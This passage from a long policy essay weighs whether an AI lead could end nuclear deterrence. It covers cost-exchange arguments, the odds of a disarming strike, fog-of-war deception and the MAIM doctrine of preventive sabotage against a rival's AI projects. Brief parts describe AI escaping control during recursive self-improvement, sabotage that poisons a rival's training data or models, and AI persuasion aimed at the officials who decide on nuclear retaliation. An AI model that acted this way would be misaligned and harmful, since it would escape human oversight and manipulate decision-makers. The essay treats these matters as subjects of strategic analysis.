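3. Together, these technologies remove the rival's ability to retaliate.
4. The rival cannot catch up or adapt in time.
5. The leader can then coerce the rival.

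The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control its own AI, which is the case that Geist and Lohn left out in 2018.

Faster research would matter for deterrence because states plan their nuclear forces over decades. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the science would have reached the point otherwise expected in about 2130. The last of the twelve new American missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol, but sensing would already be fifty years beyond what anyone would have expected at the end of that submarine's service life. Pruet and colleagues present this as an illustration and acknowledge that there are few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. AI has already made discoveries in mathematics,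 where proofs can be checked without physical experiments, but new undersea sensors have to be built and tested at sea.

There is somewhat better evidence that a leader would gain many technologies at once. Pruet and colleagues note that frontier models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time, so the first group to reach one important threshold may be the first to reach many. This breadth is the main difference from the worry of 2018, when RAND's participants mostly discussed one new capability, such as tracking mobile launchers, and could suggest a specific countermeasure, such as attacking the sensors. A state with automated research might threaten launchers, submarines and silos at the same time, build defences against any missiles that survived, and respond quickly to each countermeasure.

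Combining technologies helps an attacker because each can make up for the failures of another. Suppose a rival has 200 missiles. A first strike that destroys 90 percent of them leaves 20, and a missile defence that stops 90 percent of a full salvo also lets 20 through. If the attacker had both, only 2 would get through. The combination could therefore sharply raise π, the chance in the break-even calculation that a first strike prevents retaliation, even though neither system is close to perfect.

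Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* names three conditions that an attacker must meet to gain a decisive advantage. It must stop the rival from launching its missiles on warning, before the incoming warheads land, find most of the rival's hidden forces, and reduce what is left to a number that its own missile defence can handle. If each condition independently had an even chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be one in eight. The conditions are not really independent, because the same AI lead would help with all of them, so on these assumptions the true figure would lie between one in eight and one in two. Whether the individual technologies could work depends more on oceans, sensors and interceptors than on AI.

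The premise that the rival cannot catch up has the least support. Amodei argues that countermeasures will require comparable AI, and that a lead could grow because each generation of AI helps build the next. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch deck predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. But no such lead had appeared between countries by 2026, when Pimpale estimated that the United States was about seven months ahead of China and thought that China could easily take the lead.

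The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* compares advanced AI with the arrival of intercontinental missiles in the 1950s. If the United States had suddenly acquired a complete missile force in the middle of that decade, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike. In reality, the technology arrived slowly enough for the Soviet Union to respond. The essay concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time, and that the value of this time depends on whether the state has its own AI industry. China has one and could probably use the time to protect its deterrent, while Russia has almost none. The case that advanced AI could end deterrence is therefore weakest for China, the rival that most of these authors have in mind.

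Adapting could still take a great deal of work. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) compares the task to that of the early nuclear age, when states developed arms control, deterrence doctrine, missile defences and civilian bunkers in response to one new kind of weapon.

To coerce its rival, a leader would also have to reveal what it can do. Pimpale thinks an open build-up might persuade the rival to give in without a fight, but would also give it time to work on countermeasures. A secret build-up would avoid this, but the rival wouldn't give in to a capability it didn't know about, so the leader would gain only by launching a nuclear attack. It would then have to accept the deaths the attack caused and the risk that some of the rival's missiles survived.

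### The cost-exchange argument

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, has made the most concrete case that an AI lead could end deterrence. He imagines a world in the mid-2030s where AI does most programming and routine office work and can take over much of engineering design. His argument does not require superintelligence. He thinks the United States could briefly have disarmed the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and that nuclear arsenals have been safe since then because a disarming strike would cost too much, not because it is physically impossible.

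Pimpale takes the cost-exchange ratio from Cold War debates about missile defence. The ratio compares what one side spends on an additional weapon with what the other side must spend to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, defence is at a disadvantage because it requires ten times as much spending. If AI lowered the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, defence would require only a tenth as much spending. A state planning a first strike could then afford enough interceptors to stop the missiles its attack had missed.

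His evidence that prices could fall this far comes from the aerospace industry, which would build most of the missiles, satellites and interceptors:

- A 2021 index by Edward Felten and co-authors puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate.
- At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of spending. Sales and administration account for another 21 to 22 percent. Pimpale thinks AI could do most of this work.
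- A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price pays for design and testing, spread over a small number of units.

Military products might become cheaper still, because their prices include a great deal of paperwork and the high wages of staff with security clearances.

Pimpale concludes that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. That date assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace. His forecast for software already looks slow. He expected AI to complete several-day tasks on its own in the early 2030s, but by December 2026 models often finished work that would take a skilled person a day or more. He considers hardware design more speculative because current models are poor at physical reasoning.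 He estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to turn that lead into the ability to disarm a rival.

### Production, testing and the rival's costs

In the worked example, the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale predicts only a tenfold fall in cost. The interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and neither side would have a cost advantage.

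Even a tenfold fall in spending is hard to justify from the company accounts. The rest of the two companies' spending, 31 to 51 percent, goes on producing and launching rockets. If AI did all the research and administration for free and production costs stayed the same, total spending would fall to between a third and a half of its present level. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to cut production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale fairly replies that production includes a lot of engineering work and overpriced parts, but parts like star trackers are expensive largely because companies make so few of them. Anyone who ordered thousands would pay less, with or without AI. The exposure index doesn't show whether costs would fall that far either, since it ranks industries by how much AI could affect their work and does not estimate savings.

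In the longer version of his argument, Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of an American ground-based interceptor from about $70 million to about $3 million. But each interceptor sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for labour and materials that AI would not make much cheaper. With the silo included, the cost falls from $91 million to $24 million, less than a fourfold reduction. Several interceptors could share a site, as he suggests, and each could carry many small kill vehicles, the devices that hit the warheads. Both changes would help, but the attacker would then be relying on new designs as well as cheap labour.

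Interceptors in orbit have a worse problem, because each covers a given launch site only briefly as it circles the Earth, so a state needs a great many to have one in the right place. Pimpale estimates that it takes 10,000 of them to stop one missile, and 100,000 to stop ten fired in succession from the same place. He prices the larger number at about $20 billion, or $200,000 each including launch. The defence would therefore have to spend another $2 billion for every missile the retaliating side added to the salvo, which is 2,000 times the cost of a $1 million missile and 20 times the cost of a $100 million one. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a lower figure of 1,600 interceptors for a single North Korean missile, or $320 million at Pimpale's price, and many times that number for a modern missile with faster engines.

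Pimpale reasonably replies that the attacker would face only the missiles that survived a first strike, and that the United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence. A submarine carries 10 to 20 missiles, so the constellation might have to grow to 200,000 interceptors to deal with one submarine that escaped. That would cost $40 billion, which a superpower could afford. This argument shows that a rich state might be able to pay a very high price per missile if very few were left, but not that AI has made defence cheaper than offence, which is the separate question of cost exchange. A rival could still make the defence unaffordable by adding missiles or grouping its submarines. The estimate of $20 billion for 100,000 interceptors also assumes that launch prices fall to $100 per kilogram. At the current price of about $1,600, launching that many one-tonne interceptors would cost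 $160 billion.

Experiments, manufacturing and testing are limits as well as money. Pimpale cites Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the part of a job that cannot go faster limits the speed of the whole. If experiments take up half of a project's time and AI cannot shorten them, even instant design work will only halve the total. He calls mass production the largest technical uncertainty in missile defence, because much manufacturing knowledge exists only in workers' experience. A disarming strike is especially hard to test. A state would have only one chance to carry it out, and although it could test a single interceptor many times, it could never rehearse the whole attack against a real enemy.

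Pimpale's ratio also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. In his example, if missiles also became ten times cheaper, they would cost $100,000 each, as much as the interceptors, and the defence would lose its advantage. In the longer version he assumes that both the United States and China have brought AI into their defence industries, so both should see their costs fall. He expects a missile defence of this size to take three to five years to build, and everyone would be able to see the work. If the leader were seven months ahead, the rival would have AI as good as the leader's original system before the first year was over, so the leader would have to keep widening its lead throughout construction. Pimpale thinks this could happen if better AI speeds up AI research and governments stop secrets from leaking between laboratories, but he also describes how quickly those secrets leak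 now. The assumption that the rival's costs stay the same is much more plausible for Russia, which he expects to depend on open models several years behind the best.

A rival that could not compete on cost might turn to a different kind of deterrent. Pimpale considers "salted" nuclear bombs, which are designed to produce as much fallout as possible. A state would detonate them on its own territory and let the wind carry the fallout to the enemy, so there would be no missile to intercept. He thinks enough of them would probably deter even a state with a large AI lead, although most of the fallout would land on the country that detonated them, and an attacker might destroy them first. The lagging state could also seek a treaty, but the leader would want large concessions in return for giving up a growing advantage. He thinks the lagging state's best chance is to act early, while it can still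 narrow the gap by disrupting the leader's AI development, which is also the reasoning behind MAIM.

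## The case that nuclear deterrence survives AGI

Pimpale's calculations deal mainly with what a state with a large lead in AI could afford to build. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think such a state would still face a harder problem, because its leader would have to risk the country on an attack that nobody had ever tried. They made this case in a *Foreign Affairs* article, republished as *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), and in their interview with 80,000 Hours.

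They accept that AI could help an attacker find hidden weapons, disrupt NC3 and intercept missiles, and that a sudden leap in AI might change their conclusion. But they expect nuclear-armed states to keep their ability to retaliate if those states have time to adapt. They draw on theorists such as Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, who held that nuclear weapons make a contest between states depend more on nerve than on strength. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage on issues that Russian leaders care about enough to risk nuclear war.

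### Near-certainty against every weapon

To avoid retaliation, an attacker has to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and silo at about the same time. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so if even one survived, the attacker probably couldn't achieve any meaningful victory.

Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 percent. If the rival also has 100 mobile launchers, the odds get much worse:

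| Chance of destroying each target | All 10 submarines | All 10 submarines and 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 90% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system that fails against only one target in a hundred would therefore leave at least one weapon intact two times out of three.

But the outcomes might not be independent. Suppose the attacker relies on one AI system that has a 5 percent chance of failing completely and otherwise finds every submarine. The attacker still has a 95 percent chance of destroying any particular submarine, but its chance of destroying all ten rises from 60 to 95 percent. Failure is much worse for the attacker, however, because all ten submarines survive if the shared system fails, whereas the most likely failure with independent outcomes leaves only one.

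Dependence can also work against the attacker. If the attacker has too few aircraft to cover the whole fleet, destroying one submarine may make destroying another less likely. In the worst case, the chance of destroying all ten falls to 50 percent, even though the chance for each is still 95 percent. If the first explosion warns the other crews, the chance of destroying their submarines will also fall.

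The attacker also wouldn't know these percentages, because it could never rehearse the whole attack. Winter-Levy points out that cyberattacks on NC3 have the same problem. Testing malware on the real network might look like the start of a nuclear strike, so the attacker would have to practise on a model, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

Lalwani adds that nobody could be certain where all of a rival's weapons were without being certain they had seen through every countermeasure. Suppose the attacker believes it has a 90 percent chance of complete success, but allows a 20 percent chance that the rival has an unknown countermeasure that would make the strike fail. Its overall chance of success drops to 72 percent. With the same costs as in the earlier break-even calculation, the prize needed to justify an attack rises from about 12 to about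 40.

Finally, a leader would have to order a disarming strike. Lalwani imagines an official telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty. The president might not believe it, and even if he did, he might not be sure enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy thinks leaders would fear retaliation more than losing the AI race, because they know what nuclear war looks like and can only guess what life under a rival's AGI would be like. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but that its success would not be certain enough to justify the risk.

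This is the most persuasive part of the argument, though it relies on leaders being sceptical. Research on automation bias gives some reason to doubt that they would be. A president whose AI system had been right about everything else for several years might trust it about submarines too, even though that record would be weak evidence that it could find them all.

### Two cities or twenty

Pimpale defines a successful counterforce strike less strictly, as one that destroys almost all of the enemy's nuclear forces, so that the attacker avoids "unacceptable damage". Nuclear strategists have long disputed whether that is good enough, and Winter-Levy describes both sides in the interview.

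Most academics hold that once a rival can retaliate with even a small part of its arsenal, the number of surviving weapons matters little. If AI helped the United States destroy 90 percent of Russia's weapons, the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the United States. They consider seeking the ability to destroy most of a rival's arsenal pointless and dangerous. Supporters of damage limitation think there is a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Fewer academics hold this view, but damage limitation has long been American policy.

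In the break-even model, this disagreement greatly changes how large a prize would justify an attack. In the ten-submarine example, the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each submarine, an up-front cost of 1, and damage of 100 if the whole fleet retaliates. If any surviving submarine counts as total failure, attacking makes sense only for a prize worth at least about 69. If the odds of finding and destroying the submarines stay the same, but each survivor does a tenth of the damage and the attacker wins the prize anyway, a prize worth 6 is enough, because on average half a submarine survives and the expected damage is 5.

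Part of the gap between 6 and 69 is technical, because it depends on what the surviving weapons could do. A submarine with 200 warheads could destroy far more than two cities, so the lower figure is generous to the attacker. Losing two cities is more realistic if the survivors are a few mobile launchers, or if missile defences stop most of what a submarine fires. The rest of the gap is political, and better sensors would not resolve it. Winter-Levy argues that nobody can say in advance what damage a country would find unacceptable, since it depends on the stakes, the leaders and their psychology.

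The temptation to attack also depends on what the leader expects to happen otherwise. In peacetime, a leader who doesn't attack expects to lose no cities, so losing even two would be terrible. In a crisis, a leader convinced that the enemy is about to strike may compare losing two cities with losing twenty. An imperfect capability is therefore most tempting when leaders are frightened and short of time.

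A state might get some benefit from damage limitation without ever attacking. Supporters argue that a rival will take American threats to escalate more seriously if it believes the United States could greatly reduce the harm from retaliation. This could matter most for allies. De Gaulle's doubt that the United States would trade New York for Paris would have less force if an American president expected to save most American cities.

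Damage limitation is a serious objection to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, because a state could gain leverage from it well before it could be certain of destroying every weapon. But it gives much less support to the idea of a strategic monopoly, because a rival that can still destroy two cities can deter many of the demands that a leader in AI might make.

### Geist and the fog of war

Edward Geist, who wrote RAND's 2018 paper with Andrew Lohn, later gave a more theoretical reason to think that attackers will remain uncertain. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), he argues that computers, however powerful, cannot be relied on to "lift the fog of war". Military leaders have often expected otherwise. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's 2025 review of the book, repeats Geist's example of General Ronald Fogelman, the head of the US Air Force, who predicted in 1996 that it would become possible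 in the first quarter of the new century to track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. That period has ended, and Russia and China still rely on mobile launchers.

Geist's first reason is that data can be wrong. A sensor may be faulty, or an enemy may have planted false information. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of which ones are unreliable. More data may not help the analyst choose that theory, because the new data could also be unreliable.

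His second reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Ten reports that may each be true or false allow 1,024 combinations, and fifty allow more than a quadrillion. Extra reports can rule out some combinations, but they also give the computer more to reconcile. A good algorithm doesn't have to check every combination, but Geist argues that the work can still grow faster than the available computing power. An attacker needs an answer before the launchers move again.

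Lin, a researcher at Stanford, admires the book but points out two limits to the second reason. First, it applies to the worst possible cases, and a real battlefield may be easier. Second, a computer can often find a nearly optimal answer with much less work than finding the best one would take. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern goes further and rejects the general argument that complexity will keep AI weak. He argues that it leaves out the extra resources an AI could use, and that a small advantage in intelligence can produce a much larger advantage in results.

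These objections are strong against the claim that AI cannot greatly improve tracking, but weaker against the claim that it cannot guarantee a disarming strike. An approximate answer that locates nine submarines out of ten would be a major success in most kinds of war and very useful for damage limitation, but the tenth submarine could still retaliate. The defender also has every reason to make tracking as hard as possible. As Lin notes, it knows its own forces better than the attacker does and can use its own simulations to test countermeasures. The attacker would have to plan without knowing what they were.

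Geist expects AI to help with this too. *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a review in Insight Turkey, describes what he calls "fog-of-war machines", systems that combine faked images, false radio and radar signals, and objects designed to fool an AI classifier. They are meant to give an enemy several plausible pictures of what is happening and no quick way to choose between them. Because the techniques that might help one state find a submarine can also help another hide it, Geist expects states to protect their arsenals by "impairing their adversaries' situational awareness".

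Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, contrasts Geist's view with Hendrycks and colleagues' fear of a disarming strike. Geist argues that deterrence can hold because an attacker never fully trusts what it sees. But the two sides may be imagining different situations. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about one state having superintelligence while its rivals do not. A fog-of-war machine built with much weaker AI might not fool a state with superintelligence, although many simple ways of hiding weapons don't require advanced AI.

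Deception is not reliably stabilising either, as RAND's "subversionists" pointed out in 2018. If the kind of fakes that hide a missile launcher got into an early-warning network, they could hide a real attack or make officers see one that isn't there.

In the book, Geist is much more doubtful that better sensing will make arsenals vulnerable. This is consistent with the 2018 paper, which warned about the fear of a disarming strike but never claimed that one would work. A library catalogue's summary of the book makes the same distinction, that AI could have a huge effect on stability even if retaliatory forces stay safe. The book could be mistaken for a change of mind because a news story about the paper, reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project, emphasised a "significant potential" for AI to undermine the foundations of nuclear security.

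Geist mostly extended his earlier view. He turned the subversionists' argument about deception into a general theory and became more sceptical of tracking. The comparison is imperfect because the 2018 paper had two authors and reported the opinions of many workshop participants.

His choice of subject changed more clearly. He and Lohn had set superintelligence aside in 2018, but RAND's list of his publications includes a 2025 paper on the fundamental limits of AGI, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that humanity will benefit from AI only if a global security architecture keeps competing powers reasonably stable.

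### From technological lead to political control

Even if an attacker solved all these problems and could disarm its rival, Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that it could simply impose its will. They give several historical examples.

The first is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The United States did not use it to attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy says American leaders did not think the public would tolerate such an attack, and did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor. The monopoly did not make the Soviet Union obedient either, since the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it had nuclear weapons.

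This example is useful because it involves a real and temporary advantage in the most powerful weapon of its time. But the American arsenal was small for most of those years, so a lack of means may explain some of the restraint. If Pimpale is right that the United States could briefly have disarmed the Soviet Union in the 1950s, that decade is a better test, because the United States had the means and still held back. Even so, both examples concern the same democratic government soon after a world war. They show that a state with a decisive advantage may choose not to use it, but give little idea of how often states would make that choice.

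Destroying an army is easier than governing people who are willing to keep resisting. In Vietnam and Afghanistan, the United States had far better technology than its opponents and still lost after many years of fighting. But neither the Vietnamese communists nor the Taliban threatened the survival of the United States, so it had good reason to limit its effort and eventually leave. A government that thought its future depended on winning might be much more ruthless. AGI could also reduce the number of soldiers, interpreters and informers that an occupation needs. Amodei fears AI-run surveillance and propaganda partly because they would make control much easier.

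North Korea is the best evidence for a narrower claim, that great wealth does not cancel out a nuclear deterrent. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times larger than North Korea's, but they have struggled to make it do anything it strongly opposes. This case cannot show what would happen to a state whose deterrent had stopped working, because North Korea's still works. Nuclear weapons also cannot explain all of North Korea's resistance, since it could threaten Seoul with artillery before it had them.

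A country that leads in AI might also try to gain an advantage over a rival without provoking nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that it could weaken the rival in steps too small to justify nuclear war, or use persuasion to manipulate the people who decide whether to retaliate. Winter-Levy agrees that new forms of competition might bypass nuclear weapons, but says that states have had very mixed results when they used sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns to coerce nuclear-armed opponents. Those results are a reason to expect that the leading country would have difficulty too, but people ran those campaigns, so the evidence is weaker if AGI turns out to be much better at persuasion than any intelligence service.

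The Modern War Institute recommends Cold War writing on nuclear strategy to people who study AI, provided they read it with discernment. That advice seems right for these examples, which together make it hard to believe that a technological lead would automatically turn into world domination but do not show that a state would be safe without a deterrent.

### The price of survival

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to last because threatened states will respond, but they do not find this very comforting. Winter-Levy calls the cycle of moves and countermoves "essentially a form of nuclear arms racing". It would be expensive and make rivals more hostile and suspicious.

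Some of the responses would also make accidents more likely. A state that feared for its mobile missiles might build more warheads and put more of them on the road. It might order its launchers to drive faster, so that an attacker had to search a larger area, and to send fewer signals that an enemy could intercept. Because the crews would be harder to contact, the state might also let them launch without waiting for orders from the capital. If it feared for its command system, it might cut the number of steps needed to retaliate. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think these changes would be especially dangerous in states with fewer resources and less experience managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

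These measures could all protect the second strike and still raise the overall risk of nuclear war. They would lower π, the chance that a disarming attack works, which gives rivals less reason to attack deliberately. But more weapons would also be moving around, and more people would be able to fire them by mistake.

In 2026 Horowitz still held his 2019 view that states are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways if they doubt their ability to retaliate. They might do so even if AI never lived up to predictions, so loud claims that AGI will soon end deterrence could do harm whether or not they are true.

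For this reason, Winter-Levy and Lalwani want officials to speak carefully in public about racing to build AI or being first to a "wonder weapon". They also want governments to take seriously the possibility of a very fast leap in AI, check their nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, and bring AI experts into nuclear policy. These aims can conflict, because a government that visibly prepares for AI to threaten its arsenal may convince its rivals to worry about theirs.

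## The case that the race to AGI is the main nuclear danger

A government that fears for its nuclear arsenal can build more missiles or attack the laboratories and data centres where its rival is developing the AI. Researchers wrote little about such attacks in the early studies. Boulanin and colleagues came closest when they observed that a rival's mere investment in AI could frighten a state. Writers on AGI have added that the frightened state might try to destroy the rival's facilities before they produce any weapon.

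This extends the early conclusion that a state's beliefs about its rival's AI can affect nuclear stability. In 2018 the worry was that a state would overestimate a tracking system its rival already had. By contrast, a state that fears AGI might start a war over a capability that does not exist yet and may never exist.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival's AI project will leave it at the rival's mercy, and a 10 percent chance that the rival will lose control of the AI. If it counts either disaster as a loss of 100, its expected loss from leaving the project alone is 30. An attack that halved both chances would reduce that loss by 15, so attacking would make sense if the expected harm from the attack itself, including retaliation, were below 15. Nobody can measure either chance before the AI is built, so the decision depends almost entirely on what leaders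 believe about it.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers on these dangers, written for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In one of them, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that a state might feel an overwhelming need to strike first if it believed a rival's AI was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Brundage calls this a "preemptive war", though the usual term would be "preventive war".

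### How MAIM is meant to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They think fear of preventive attack could keep the peace, in a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

Their argument starts with a state that tries to reach superintelligence first. If it succeeds and keeps control of the AI, it may gain a strategic monopoly over its rivals. If it loses control, the AI may threaten everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect.

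Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about losing control during what they call an "intelligence recursion", when AI takes over all the work of developing better AI. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think a state that did this at full speed would probably lose control, and that governments might still take the risk if they thought the alternative was defeat. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

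The early studies gave loss of control little weight. It matters much more in MAIM, mainly because a government that expects a rival to lose control of its AI may attack the project while it still can, whether or not its fear is justified. Even if Geist and Lohn are right that nuclear strategy would be useless after superintelligence arrived, they may have left out the years in which states would be trying to prevent its arrival.

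A state first has to find out what its rival is building. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be easy at most AI companies, where a single unknown flaw in the software of Slack or the iPhone would let a spy in. If the state decides that the project is too dangerous, it can respond with increasing force:

1. It can sabotage the project secretly. Insiders or hackers might tamper with the training data or the model so that the finished AI performs badly, much as the Stuxnet worm secretly damaged Iran's nuclear programme.
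2. It can launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or on nearby power plants.
3. It can destroy data centres with missiles or other weapons, although Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary.
4. It can threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The leading state knows this, so it expects to lose its project before finishing it and doesn't try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the United States and China are already in this position and that no treaty is needed.

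They also explain why the leader could not easily escape the standoff. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the project might cost several hundred billion dollars. A rival could sabotage it during construction, recruit someone inside or threaten a different target. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, to build them far from cities and to make clear in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project. They hope the standoff will give states time and reason to accept inspections, so that AI development can continue more safely, and they do not want it to last for decades.

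### Seeing the project and drawing a line

Delaney reviewed the original paper, its critics and a reply to them by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, then put rough odds on each part of the argument. For simplicity, he assumed that the United States was in the lead and that China might attack:

| Claim, if those above it hold | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
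| China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM slows AI development. The same figures give about a 17 percent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. This is the most dangerous outcome in the model, though it would not always lead to war, since the United States might continue development in better-protected data centres. Even in most of the cases where MAIM slows development, China has carried out its threats, and a deterrent is supposed to make that unnecessary.

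China may not recognise the danger in time. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese spies might follow an American project closely and their leaders still misjudge what it could do. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who wrote the opening paper in the RAND collection, considers this uncertainty the main danger of the race, because much AI progress is in datasets, private code and computing clusters that outsiders cannot easily assess. Brundage is a little more hopeful, because training a leading model takes a lot of specialised hardware and electricity. From these, outsiders can tell how much computing power a state has, but not what it is doing with it.

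Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that such intelligence could ever be reliable enough to justify a war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he also argues that there is no obvious point at which a state should attack. Delaney describes how a leader could exploit this by making each training run only slightly larger than the last, so that no single step seemed worth a crisis. Even AI that improves itself, which might look like a natural limit, could develop gradually.

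Hendrycks and colleagues would deal with this by having states make their intentions clear beforehand. Delaney adds that a vague threat can also work. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the possibility still makes Russia more careful. He thinks China could also begin with minor sabotage, which would show that it was serious and leave time to negotiate.

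Secret sabotage, however, makes a poor warning. NATO and Russia can both see an aircraft cross a border, but sabotage of a training run is hard to notice because runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks partly for this reason. An American company might blame a failed run on faulty software, fix it and continue, while China believed it had sent a clear warning. If China claimed responsibility to make the message clear, it would lose the protection of secrecy.

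### Sabotage that works and stays limited

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks AI computing is centralised enough to be fairly easy to sabotage or destroy. They may be thinking of different tasks. An attacker might need to disable only a few sites to interrupt one training run, but would need to hit many more to cripple a country's AI industry.

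Data centres have already proved vulnerable in war. On 1 March 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. The strikes cut off power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water caused further damage. But Iran was already at war with the United States and the sites were in its own region, so the attack is weak evidence of whether China could do the same across North America, or how the United States would respond.

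Cyberattacks are less provocative, but they may not do enough. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* that even states with strong cyber forces have made few very damaging attacks during wars. AI companies may also get better at protecting themselves, partly by using AI to find and fix flaws in their software. If cyberattacks and secret sabotage stopped working, a state that wanted to stop its rival could only use missiles. Better security could therefore make a large attack more likely, even while preventing many small ones.

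Destroying data centres would also not stop algorithms and chips from improving. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect these improvements to eventually let a state build advanced AI without huge data centres, which would leave attackers with no obvious target. They conclude that sabotage could slow AI down but not stop it permanently.

A state that is behind may also prefer to steal the AI. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist whose paper in the collection is about preventing these attacks, suggests that China might let the United States reach AGI first, copy its work and try to make better use of it. Sabotage would then destroy what China hoped to steal. This plan is realistic because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report, leading AI companies cannot prevent a well-resourced state from stealing their models and probably won't be able to soon.

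Retaliation is the most important consideration for nuclear risk. Mueller thinks American and Chinese nuclear weapons already discourage large attacks on either country's AI industry. He is equally sure that some attacks would be too small, subtle or hard to trace to provoke a nuclear response, but nobody knows exactly where that limit is. The safest sabotage is therefore likely to be the least effective, and an attacker that needs to delay its rival for long would have to take greater risks. Delaney's list of possible Chinese attacks includes nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse could destroy electronics across much of the country. He considers this far less likely than cyberattacks, but a few such explosions might set American AI back by years.

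An attacker could also hit the wrong site. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that hides its AI work, leading its rival to conclude wrongly that a particular data centre is training the most advanced model yet. The rival fires missiles at it to enforce the standoff. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections partly to avoid such mistakes, by helping states tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services. They also propose putting data centres in remote places, which would reduce deaths from an attack but might make leaders more willing to order one.

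### Where the comparison with MAD breaks down

MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction (MAD) in that each side can damage something valuable that the other cannot fully protect. In both cases, better defences can reduce stability. Hendrycks and colleagues use as their model the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. They expect MAIM to add another shared vulnerability rather than replace nuclear deterrence.

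But under MAIM a state threatens to attack first because of a research project, whereas under MAD it threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Mazarr therefore argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", which was stable because neither side could gain by striking first.

A state with a secure second strike can wait to see whether a warning is real, because it can still retaliate from submarines long after a war has begun. A state that relies on sabotage can't wait as long, because a rival that reached superintelligence might be able to block any further attack. This recreates the pressure to act early that secure nuclear forces were meant to remove. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

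Sabotage is also a much smaller punishment than nuclear retaliation, which could destroy a country. Successful sabotage might set a country back a few months and destroy some expensive equipment. A government might risk losing a data centre, especially if it could rebuild, even if it would never risk its cities.

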